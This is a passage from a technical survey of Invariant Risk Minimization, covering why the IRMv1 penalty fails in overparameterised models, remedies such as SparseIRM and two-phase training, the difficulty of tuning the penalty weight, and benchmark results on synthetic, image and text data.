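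With the logistic loss, an example with the correct sign and a score of size m contributes m/(1 + e^m) to the derivative. This is 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.00045 at m = 10, but never exactly zero. If a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores can make the penalty arbitrarily small.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) works out when the IRMv1 penalty stops discriminating in a linear model. The covariates are invariant features, spurious features and random features unrelated to the outcome. If there are more covariates than training examples, a predictor that uses all of them reaches the IRMv1 objective's minimum of zero. A predictor that uses only the invariant features usually does worse because the outcome is noisy. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a predictor that ignores the invariant features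 also reaches zero. This holds for any choice of environments.

The number of covariates itself matters, even if most of them are harmless. A hundred columns of irrelevant measurements may make a hospital's model flexible enough to fit every patient.

The two-variable problem, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows what such a model learns. With 1,000 examples, half from each environment, and 100,000 added columns of pure noise, each with variance 1/100,000, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise columns must fit whatever error X1 and X2 leave, and larger errors need larger weights, so keeping the weights small favours small errors. The result is close to the ERM solution, which relies mostly on X2. On new data the noise columns add a variance of only about 0.01, so the predictor behaves like ERM,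 although its training penalty is zero in both environments.

If weights on the causes and weights on the effects both fit the training data exactly, both have zero error and zero penalty under IRMv1, so the preference for small weights determines which solution is chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that searching for invariance would counteract that preference in this situation.

A network with more parameters than training examples may still not interpolate them. The Colored MNIST network used in the experiments above has 392 inputs and two hidden layers of 390 units, which gives it about 306,000 parameters, several times the number of images. Yet in the original experiment IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%. To fit the data exactly, the network would have had to memorise the quarter of labels that were flipped at random, and training stopped well before that.

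### Why every interpolating method can fail

A different penalty might still pick out an invariant predictor among all the exact fits. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some high-dimensional problems no method can do so reliably. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the covariates form a vector of length d:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

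The vectors μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular, and their directions are random and unknown to the learner. The noise has the same variance in every coordinate. Only θ, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, differs between environments, so the position along μ_s is the single spurious feature. With unlimited data, two environments would be enough for IRM here, so any failure must come from the finite sample.

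The argument for a linear classifier w has three steps:

1. When d is very large, the training examples are the only source of information about μ_c and μ_s. Any part of w that isn't a combination of training examples is almost perpendicular to both vectors, so it can be ignored. That leaves w = Σ β_i·y_i·x_i, with one weight β_i per example.
2. The noise makes different examples almost perpendicular to one another, so the score of an example depends mainly on its own β_i. To classify every example correctly by some margin, w needs roughly every β_i to be positive.
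3. Let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of the weights in the two environments. The reliance of w on μ_s is proportional to θ₁B₁ + θ₂B₂, and its reliance on μ_c to B₁ + B₂.

If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, ignoring the spurious feature requires B₁ = 0. But B₁ is a sum of positive numbers, so the classifier can ignore the spurious feature only if it does not fit the first environment.

The damage depends on the strength of the two signals. Suppose μ_s is twice as long as μ_c, the first environment has 800 examples, the second has 100, and every example gets the same weight. When θ = 1, the spurious signal then contributes 4 × 800/900 ≈ 3.6 times as much to the average score as the invariant signal. At θ = −1, the spurious signal pushes the score in the wrong direction and outweighs the invariant signal, so the classifier does worse than chance.

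The theorem states that for any sample sizes above 65 and any required margin up to a certain limit, however small, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d for which:

- a simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training data with probability at least 99%;
- any learned classifier that fits the data with the required margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%, again with probability at least 99%;
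- a method that does not interpolate reaches a worst-case error as low as one likes.

The classifier μ_c is invariant and fits all the training data exactly, but the data don't distinguish it from the many other classifiers that also fit exactly.

The theorem covers only some high-dimensional problems. The proof takes d to be at least of the order of n². Unless one environment is much smaller than the other or the margin is large, the spurious signal must also be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one, and θ₂ can't be too far below zero. If θ₂ is strongly negative, the positive weights in the two environments can cancel. Wald and colleagues conclude that the theorem "essentially precludes any interpolating learning rule from being consistently invariant", which is fair if "consistently" means across all such problems.

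They also show that the theorem applies to IRMv1. For the logistic loss on data that a linear classifier can separate, they add a small penalty on the size of the weights and let it shrink to zero. The IRMv1 solution then approaches the same limit as ERM, the classifier with the largest possible margin, because the examples with the smallest margins dominate both the loss and the invariance penalty.

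The simulations used the 800 and 100 examples above, with θ values of 1 and 0. When d was small, IRMv1 and four other methods for handling differences between environments were clearly more robust than ERM. As d rose above about a hundred, all five methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, and for larger d IRMv1 was nearly identical to ERM. The failure begins at far smaller dimensions than the proof requires. The simulations had one spurious feature throughout, so neither d_e nor E can explain the decline.

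### Learning invariance in a second phase

The successful method in the theorem has two phases, each using a separate half of the data. The first phase computes a classifier for each environment, w₁ and w₂, without trying to make them invariant. The second phase finds the best combination v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ on the other half, under the constraint that examples with y = 1 have the same average score in both environments. Because this phase chooses only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, it can't fit its half of the data exactly, so the constraint can still rule out combinations whose average scores differ between environments.

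For example, let θ be 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half of w₁ from w₂ leaves 0.5μ_c, with no spurious part. The subtraction also halves the invariant signal and combines the noise of both classifiers, so the method needs more data than ordinary training. With θ values of 1 and 0, the constraint sets v₁ to zero, which discards everything learned from the first environment. In the simulations, the two-phase method remained robust as d grew.

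Wald and colleagues also tried it on Waterbirds, images of water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds of water or land. They passed each image through a fixed network, generated between 50 and 2,500 random features from the output, and trained a linear classifier on those features. Adding random features enlarges the model without changing the images. For this test they used a fairness penalty, meant to equalise the rate of missed water birds across the two backgrounds.

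In ordinary training, the penalty reduced the gap between the two rates only until there were about 1,000 features, enough for the classifier to fit all 4,795 training images. Interpolation can begin with far fewer features than examples because a classifier only has to get each label right. The two-phase version reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The gain is modest and comes from a different penalty, but the pattern matches the theory.

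### Wider networks and sparse ones

Zhou and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST while varying the width of a network with three hidden layers. The images, the single spurious feature and the two environments stayed the same. The table gives test accuracy with 50,000 training images. The last column gives results for ERM on images without the spurious colour.

| Units per layer | ERM | IRMv1 | SparseIRM | ERM, no spurious colour |
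|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9% | 59.8% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| 160 | 20.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| 390 | 22.4% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| 640 | 22.6% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 74.5% |

IRMv1's test accuracy was highest at a width of 160 and fell by about eight points by 640, while its training accuracy rose. With 20,000 images, the drop between the same two widths was 27 points. Test accuracy fell similarly with a penalty on differences in risk between environments, as one would expect, since that penalty is zero when every environment's risk is zero.

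The network with the best width was probably already overparameterised. If the inputs are the usual 392, a network of width 160 has about 115,000 parameters for its 50,000 images. Very small networks also did badly, and Zhou and colleagues argue that they tend to get stuck in poor local minima. Simply shrinking the network may therefore do as much harm as good.

One remedy, SparseIRM, trains a large network but limits how many parameters it can use at a time. Each parameter has an on-off switch, and training adjusts the probability that the switch is on, while keeping the sum of these probabilities within a limit K. A small K is meant to leave too little room for all the spurious and random features needed for an exact fit, so that the network does best by using the invariant features. The limit applies from the start of training. Pruning the network afterwards is riskier, because by then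 it may have neglected the invariant features.

For the linear model, they prove that the invariant features have a lower objective than any other selection within the budget if K equals the number of invariant features and n exceeds a constant plus a multiple of log d. Going from 100 covariates to 10,000 would only about double the part that depends on d. However, users don't normally know the number of invariant features, though the experiments suggest that K need not match it exactly. The theorem also concerns the best of all possible selections, which training with random switches may not find.

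SparseIRM's accuracy rose steadily with width and ended within a percentage point of that of the network trained without the spurious colour. To check whether the networks' features still encoded colour, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to predict an image's colour from them. It was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with SparseIRM's.

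They then used ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters, on two harder tasks. In one, the invariant feature is an object and the spurious one its background. In the other, the invariant feature is a small photograph and the spurious one a handwritten digit.

| Method | Object and background | Photograph and digit |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| ERM with the sparsity budget | 54.4% | 40.1% |
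| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| SparseIRM | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

Sparsity alone barely helped ERM, so the gain came from combining it with the invariance penalty. Plain IRMv1 still beat ERM by 21 and 12 points, so a very large network doesn't by itself make the penalty useless. On the second task, even SparseIRM remained about 20 points short of the network trained without the spurious feature.

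Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, addresses the same overfitting by encouraging invariance in a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that the data make plausible, instead of using a single fitted value for each parameter. With little data the posterior is wide, so the method can account for how uncertain a fit is. In the table, it beats IRMv1 by 5.6 and 8 points. In a later comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis, also with ResNet-18, it beat IRMv1 by only 1.8 points on Colored MNIST (66.5% against 64.7%) and by 0.6 points on average over four image datasets.

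### Similar environments and extrapolated penalties

Yoshida and Slavakis proposed another remedy, based on their theorem that a low training risk guarantees a low IRMv1 penalty. They saw this as a problem when environments are similar, because a spurious feature that is equally reliable in all of them can produce a low risk everywhere. The bound on the penalty depends only on the risk, so it also applies to dissimilar environments if the model is large enough to fit them all. Interpolation is the extreme case, where the training risk is zero.

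Their method imitates more diverse environments by giving some of the existing ones negative weight. This requires a penalty that averages over examples, so they square each example's derivative and then average the squares within each environment to get J_e. One version of the penalty is the largest weighted sum of the J_e, where the weights must sum to 1 and none can fall below a chosen minimum. With two environments and a minimum of −1, this is 2 × (the larger J_e) − (the smaller J_e). The other version adds the variance of the J_e to their sum.

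In the original penalty, positive and negative derivatives cancel for an invariant predictor. The new penalty squares the derivatives before averaging them, so they can't cancel. In the two-variable problem, J_e for the correct predictor, which uses only X1, is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other. For the ERM predictor, it is about 73 and 148. Both versions of the new penalty would therefore favour the ERM predictor. The method also doesn't remove the problem of interpolation, because if every example has a derivative of zero, every J_e is zero as well.

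It still improved on IRMv1 in the experiments. The first experiment had five causes and five effects of the outcome, two environments with 1,000 examples each, and an outcome that was equally noisy in both. One parameter controlled both the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The coefficients on the causes should all be 1, and the table gives their mean squared error.

| Values in the two environments | IRMv1 | Worst-combination version | Variance version |
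|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 1.15 |

IRMv1 became much less accurate as the environments grew more alike. The model had only ten parameters, so similar environments are a problem in small models too. In the last row, the best method was no better than setting all five coefficients to zero, which would give an error of 1. The results are averages over three runs, which varied widely in the first row.

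On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the worst-combination version raised it to 66.8%. During the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of both new versions. Averaged over four image datasets, the variance version gained 1.1 points and the worst-combination version lost 0.2.

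In the same experiments, replacing a network of about 0.3 million parameters with ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million, lowered IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST only from 65.7% to 64.7%. Zhou and colleagues had found a much steeper decline over a smaller range of sizes. One possible reason for the difference is that Yoshida and Slavakis selected their Colored MNIST models using data from the test environment, which can reveal overfitting that the training penalty does not detect.

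## Why tuning is costly and unreliable

Yoshida and Slavakis could use test data to choose their Colored MNIST models because the benchmark supplies it. A hospital that wants a model for patients unlike any in its records has no such data, so it must choose the settings of IRMv1 some other way. IRMv1 also has more settings to choose than ERM.

Rame, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, list the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues selected for Colored MNIST from 50 random combinations:

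- 390 units in each hidden layer
- a learning rate of 0.00049
- a weight of 0.0011 on the penalty for large parameters
- a λ of 91,257, which takes effect only at step 190 (λ is low before that)
- 501 training steps, each of which uses every training image

Papers report different values of λ even for this experiment. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,000,000.

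### When to raise the penalty

The delay until step 190 matters because a heavy penalty from the start can trap the model near zero. In the earlier example with one covariate and a true coefficient of 1, the IRMv1 objective is, apart from a constant,

30(1 − β)² + 2,000λ·β²(1 − β)²,

where β is the coefficient. If λ is below 0.12, the objective falls steadily as β goes from 0 to 1, so gradient descent reaches the right answer from any starting point in between. Above 0.12, the false minimum near zero appears. But if the model trains with a small λ until β passes 0.5, a large λ no longer pulls it back to zero.

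Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, varied when the penalty weight λ jumped during training on Colored MNIST. Test accuracy was highest when the jump came after about 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They suggest that the network first learns predictive features and then selects the stable ones. An early penalty pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned anything useful. If the penalty is applied late, the network has already started to memorise the training images, and the penalty is close to zero whatever features the network uses.

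In Krueger and colleagues' ERM runs, training accuracy reached 85%, the average accuracy from using colour alone, within a few epochs. Accuracy on greyscale images kept rising afterwards, so the network was still learning about shape. They therefore propose raising λ when training accuracy starts to exceed validation accuracy, which is a sign of memorisation and can be detected without test data. They based this rule on the same Colored MNIST runs and note that it needs testing on another task.

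Increasing λ gradually can also work. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) raised it linearly from zero on two other variants of MNIST and found this schedule crucial for IRM to converge.

### Where to start and when to stop

Training with a low λ at first amounts to starting IRMv1 from a network that ERM has partly trained. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested how much of this pretraining is best for nine methods, including IRMv1, giving each between 0 and 250 epochs of ERM first. They tried five penalty weights and used test accuracy to choose when to stop training.

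Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five weights. IRMv1 reached only 54.0% accuracy from a random start, compared with 68.9% after pretraining. Too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even when tuned using the test data, no method matched the 72.1% of a network trained without colour.

They then started networks from that colour-free solution and used the largest penalty weight in each method's range. Test accuracy drifted from its starting value for all six methods tested, as training moved the networks back towards relying on colour. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou suggest that the penalty may be too weak or may have spurious solutions of its own.

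Chen and colleagues repeated the test with plain stochastic gradient descent because Adam, the usual optimiser, takes larger steps when gradients stay small. IRMv1 still moved away from the correct solution on the version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. That version is based on the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues, where a larger λ would not help.

A better starting point helps somewhat. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained a series of networks, each pushed to find features that the earlier ones had missed, and then trained a single network to reproduce all their outputs. Starting from this network, IRMv1 reached 66.5% or 69.9%, depending on the version. The better version improved on ordinary pretraining by one point, but it required training several extra networks.

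### Learning rate and batch size

Raising λ also lowers the largest safe learning rate. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the objective, which in the one-covariate example is 60 + 4,000λ at the right answer. The limit is therefore 0.033 at λ = 0 but 0.0005 at λ = 1, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to λ. Krueger and colleagues accordingly cut the learning rate in proportion when they raised λ. This keeps training stable, but the risk term then changes the parameters only very slowly, which is a problem when many predictors have zero penalty and only the risk term can choose between them.

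Batch size has a smaller effect. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared training steps that use all 50,000 training images with steps that use about 1,000. Smaller batches raised IRMv1's average accuracy over 19 test environments from 67.1% to 68.3%. They also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of seven IRM-type methods from 2.5 to 1.1 points, so some published rankings may partly reflect batch size.

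Zhang, Sharma and colleagues think the noise in small batches helps the optimiser escape poor local minima. But batch size was not the only difference in their comparison. They retuned each method for small batches but kept the original settings for full ones. The small-batch runs also made nearly 10,000 updates in 200 epochs, compared with about 500 in the full-batch runs. Very small batches would also bring back the earlier problem of a noisy penalty estimate.

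### A good λ in one problem may be a bad one in another

With squared error, the effect of a given λ depends on the units of the outcome. Multiplying the outcome and the predictions by c multiplies the risk by c² and the penalty by c⁴. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres therefore makes the penalty 10,000 times as strong relative to the risk, for the same λ.

Classification has no such units, but the values people use still vary widely. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Krueger and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for IRM, almost a million times smaller than the value for Colored MNIST. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on two larger datasets, using IRMv1 with their extra penalty on differences in risk. On satellite images, raising the IRMv1 weight from 0.01 to 100 cut worst-group accuracy from about 34% to between 13% and 21%, depending on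 the weight of the extra penalty. On online comments, the same change moved accuracy by less than four points.

Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, found that IRM's performance also depends on the size of the true coefficients. They used the linear problem in which causes produce an outcome and the outcome produces spurious covariates. Earlier tests had often set all the true coefficients to 1, but Xiao and Madhyastha drew the weights linking the variables at random, on two scales. IRM beat ERM in all four versions of the problem on the larger scale, which gave coefficients of roughly the original size, but lost to ERM in all four on the smaller scale.

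They suggest that IRM performs poorly when the coefficients are far from its dummy multiplier of 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct predictor has zero penalty whatever its coefficients are. A weaker penalty is a more likely reason. If the true coefficient in the one-covariate example is γ, and we measure β as a fraction of γ, the objective has the same form, with λγ² in place of λ. Shrinking the coefficient from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the penalty a hundred times weaker. ERM also had an easier task on the smaller scale, because the outcome had less effect on the spurious covariates, which made them less predictive of it.

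### Compromises that no fixed λ can reach

Even a perfect optimiser can miss a good compromise between risk and penalty. Suppose there are only three predictors:

| Predictor | Risk | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 + 10λ |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6λ |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 + λ |

B has a lower objective than A only if λ is above 1.25, and a lower objective than C only if λ is below 0.8, so no λ selects B. But B is Pareto optimal, because neither A nor C beats it on both risk and penalty. Minimising a weighted sum finds only some Pareto optimal predictors.

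Chen and colleagues argue that invariant predictors can be in B's position, especially with their extra penalty. Their method, Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), first trains with ERM alone. It then recalculates the weights of the three terms at every step to bring their values towards a chosen balance. The user sets this balance through preferences instead of fixed weights, typically 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the differences in risk.

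On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 67.3% accuracy and the penalty on differences in risk alone reached 68.6%. Combining the two with fixed weights gave only 65.8%, despite the combination's better theoretical properties. PAIR raised this to 69.2%, and none of the 294 combinations of pretraining length and fixed weights that Chen and colleagues tried did better. PAIR's results changed little with the preferences, which makes it easier to tune. But the pretraining length and learning rate must still be chosen, and Chen and colleagues chose the final settings using validation data that matched the test environment.

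### Why ordinary validation favours a small λ

The usual way to choose a setting is to hold back some of the training data and keep the model that predicts it best. For λ, this rule works against the purpose of IRM. Let R be the total risk across the training environments and D the total penalty. Suppose f₁ minimises R + λ₁D and f₂ minimises R + λ₂D, where λ₂ is the larger weight. Each predictor does at least as well as the other on the objective it minimises. Adding these two inequalities shows that f₂ can't have the higher penalty, so it can't have the lower risk either. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, increasing λ therefore never lowers R, and λ = 0 does at least as well as any other value. With limited data, a small positive λ may predict the held-out data better because it reduces overfitting.

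Chen and colleagues selected IRMv1 models for Colored MNIST by validation accuracy in the training environments. The selected models had 9.9% accuracy in the environment where the correlation between colour and label reverses, compared with 10.0% for ERM.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on test data, which it attributes to spurious correlations in the validation set. Kamath and colleagues report that, on the original Colored MNIST with squared error, selecting on the training environments would choose a predictor with a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero. They know of no principled way to choose λ.

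Restricting the candidate values of λ can hide the problem. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* chose among four values by validation in the training environments, and IRM still did well on the original Colored MNIST. If the list contains no small values, validation can't choose a model close to ERM, but only because whoever wrote the list already made the important choice by leaving those values out.

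Chen and colleagues instead included the penalty in the selection rule, choosing the model with the best balance between risk and penalty. Accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still far worse than guessing, while accuracy in the other two environments fell by about five and eight points. A spurious predictor that looks invariant in training will also score well under such a rule, because the penalty does not detect it.

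### DomainBed's selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for new environments is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They built a test suite, DomainBed, that compares methods under three such rules:

1. **Training-environment validation.** Hold back part of every training environment and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data.
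2. **Leave one environment out.** Train once without each training environment, average the accuracies on the missing ones, choose the best settings, and retrain on all the environments.
3. **Test-environment validation.** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Each method gets only 20 looks at this data and can't use it to decide when to stop training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the third rule a valid benchmark, but it shows what better selection could achieve. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of test environment.

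| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-environment validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when researchers use the test data to choose its settings. Holding out a whole environment for validation should expose unstable features, but Colored MNIST has too few environments for this. One of its three environments is needed for testing, so holding out another leaves only one for training, and IRM has nothing to compare it with. If the test environment is the one where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, the correlation has the same direction in the other two, so a model that uses colour still scores well on the held-out environment.

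Losing one environment can matter in larger problems too. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation with six spurious features, IRM needed seven environments to work well. Leaving one out would mean training every trial model on only six, so the rule would choose λ by comparing models that IRM had mostly failed to make invariant.

DomainBed tries 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and repeats the whole study three times. With nine methods and seven datasets, this required training 45,900 networks, an average of 5,100 per method. Someone tuning one model on data from ten hospitals would need 20 runs under the first rule and 201 under the second.

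Twenty settings may be too few to find one that works. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in how common certain classes, digits or shades were. They tried 340 random settings for each version and level of difference. At the largest differences, IRM never beat guessing, while the penalty on differences in risk beat guessing in 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the version. At a success rate of 2%, a search of 20 settings has only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one success.

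### One test environment can mislead

Researchers who do use test data usually take it from one environment, which for Colored MNIST is the one where colour is wrong 90% of the time. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also tested models in 18 others, with colour error rates from 5% to 95%. At 90%, the game version of IRM beat Fishr, a method that matches the variance of gradients across environments, and Fishr beat IRMv1. Below 40%, the order was reversed.

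The reason is probably that the game version had learned to use colour slightly backwards. A fixed classifier's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on images whose colour matches the label and on those whose colour doesn't, so it changes linearly with the colour error rate. The game version had a lower average accuracy than IRMv1 (65.7% versus 67.1%) and a larger gap between its best and worst environments (8.8 points versus 3.4). It could only have come first at a 90% colour error rate if its accuracy rose as colour became less reliable. Choosing λ on the reversed environment alone would favour classifiers that do this.

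### Does tuning get harder as dimension rises?

None of these experiments varied the number of covariates or spurious features while keeping the search budget fixed, so they don't directly measure whether tuning gets harder as dimension rises. In the closest test, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues increased the number of model parameters by widening the layers of the Colored MNIST network. Almost all the IRM-type methods lost accuracy above 390 units, while Bayesian IRM, SparseIRM and the team's own new method held up best at 800 units or more. But Arjovsky and colleagues had selected the width of 390 together with their λ and learning rate, so wider networks may just need different settings.

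Tuning is already hard in small problems. The false minimum near zero appears even with one covariate, and most of the evidence above comes from Colored MNIST, which has a single spurious feature.

The theory does suggest that more spurious features would make tuning harder. In the earlier example, where k spurious covariates each measure the outcome with independent noise, λ must grow in proportion to k² to keep reliance on them equally low. Going from one such covariate to ten requires a λ a hundred times larger, which adds only two values to a search over powers of ten. But each run could take much longer, because plain gradient descent would need a learning rate about a hundred times smaller, and therefore about a hundred times as many steps for the risk term to have the same effect.

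The number of runs could also grow if the spurious relationships vary in more independent directions, because IRM then needs more environments and the leave-one-out rule trains one model per environment for every setting. With 20 settings, three environments require 61 runs, while the 102 environments that suffice when 100 spurious features all vary independently require 2,041. However, removing one environment from 102 loses much less information than removing one from three.

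## Results on simulated data, images, text and tables

A benchmark score combines the effects of the number of environments, the size of the model and the quality of the tuning. Simulations are easier to interpret because researchers choose how many features are spurious and how those features vary, which nobody knows for photographs or ordinary text.

### Ten causes and ten effects

In the simulation by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, IRM recovered the causal weights far more accurately than ERM. The eight versions of this experiment come from three choices:

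- A hidden variable either influences the causes, the outcome and the effects, or is absent.
- The learner sees either the covariates themselves or a random rotation of them, in which each column mixes causes with effects.
- Either the noise in the outcome or the noise in its effects changes between environments. Its standard deviation is 0.2, 2 or 5.

IRM also beat invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests subsets of covariates, by a large margin. ICP rejected most covariates as causes, so it correctly gave little weight to the effects but also gave too little weight to the true causes.

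Only one of the eight versions meets ICP's assumptions. After a rotation, no subset of the columns contains just the causes. A hidden variable links the causes to the noise in the outcome, and ICP also needs that noise to be equal in every environment. The comparison therefore supports the claim that IRM needs weaker assumptions than ICP more than it supports the claim that IRM copes better with 20 covariates. Every version had 20 covariates, so the experiment can't show what happens as the number rises.

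### Six small tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, did vary the dimensions. Their three basic problems each have five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments, with 10,000 examples per environment:

1. **Causes and effects.** This extends the two-variable regression to five causes and five effects. The environments differ only in one noise level.
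2. **Cows and camels.** Five features describe the animal and determine the label exactly. Another five describe the background, which matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of examples. The animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features.
3. **Small margin.** The invariant features separate two classes by a small gap. The spurious features separate them by a larger one, but their class means are drawn at random for each environment.

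Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a random rotation mixes all ten covariates. In the test data, Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features across examples, so these features carried no information about the outcome.

They compared IRMv1 and ERM with two other methods. AND-mask changes a parameter only if the gradients from most environments would move it in the same direction. Gradient alignment penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The table gives the test error averaged over the three environments, measured as squared error for the first problem and as the share of wrong answers for the others. The last column is for ERM trained on data whose spurious features were already shuffled.

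| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | Gradient alignment | ERM, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| The same, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| The same, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| The same, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

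IRMv1 came close to the best possible error only on the first problem. On the cow problem, its errors in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%, exactly those of a classifier that uses only the background. Using the animal features instead requires very large weights, which gradient descent takes a long time to reach. Aubin and colleagues also chose λ by validation in the training environments, which tends to favour a small λ. The cow problem has only ten covariates and 30,000 examples, so high dimension can't explain the failure.

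They then varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the small-margin problem, IRMv1's error approached its minimum at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Scrambling the covariates made no difference to IRMv1 but made AND-mask fail.

Finally, they kept three environments and added spurious features. Every method got worse on the small-margin problem. On the causes-and-effects problem, IRMv1 and AND-mask did not get worse, but gradient alignment failed with just one spurious feature.

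Adding spurious features increased the number of covariates in both problems but hurt IRMv1 in only one. The two problems differ in how their environments vary. In the causes-and-effects problem, every change between environments comes from a single noise level, so two environments can be enough for any number of effects. In the small-margin problem, the spurious means point in a new direction in each environment, so by the earlier calculation d_e + 1 environments are needed, which is six for five spurious features, as in the experiment.

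### One shortcut among 768 covariates

If the number of covariates matters less than the number of ways the spurious features vary, IRM should handle many covariates when there is only one spurious feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* comes close to testing this with real text. A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, converts each text into 768 numbers. Its weights stay fixed, and ERM or IRMv1 trains only a linear classifier on those numbers. The classifier has far fewer weights than there are training texts, so it can't fit every example.

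The three tasks are to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. There are two training environments, and the researchers created a shortcut in three different ways:

- **Planted word.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test data.
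- **Hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced the label, and the planted word indicated the value of that variable. The word was wrong about it 1% or 10% of the time in training, and always in the test data.
- **Selection.** They planted nothing, but kept texts in such proportions that an existing property, such as length, went with the label in 70% or 90% of cases. The test data contained only the exceptions.

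The table gives test accuracy, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted word | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM's test accuracy was higher than ERM's in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On new data from environments like the training ones, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM, because the shortcut still worked there. IRM's test accuracy also tended to rise as the two training environments became more different, though a small difference was often enough for it to start ignoring the shortcut.

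IRM succeeded here with 768 covariates, one shortcut and two environments. The researchers did not vary the number of covariates, so the result doesn't show that IRM handles 768 as easily as ten. But it does show that having several hundred covariates isn't enough to make IRM fail.

The researchers chose λ in a way that favoured IRM, comparing four values by their accuracy in the reversed test environment and settling on 100. In the same search, ERM beat all four versions of IRM on every task and at every level of label noise when the shortcut came from a hidden common cause. On news topics, for example, ERM scored between 78% and 88% in the search but 24% in the main results. The test conditions must have differed considerably, so IRM's gains for this kind of shortcut are less certain than its gains for the others.

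### Shortcuts that occur naturally

The same researchers also tested a shortcut that was already present in the data. Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies, and the task is to identify each person's profession. Names and pronouns reveal gender, which is correlated with profession. The researchers paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that the share of people with the usual gender for their profession was 99% in one environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test data.

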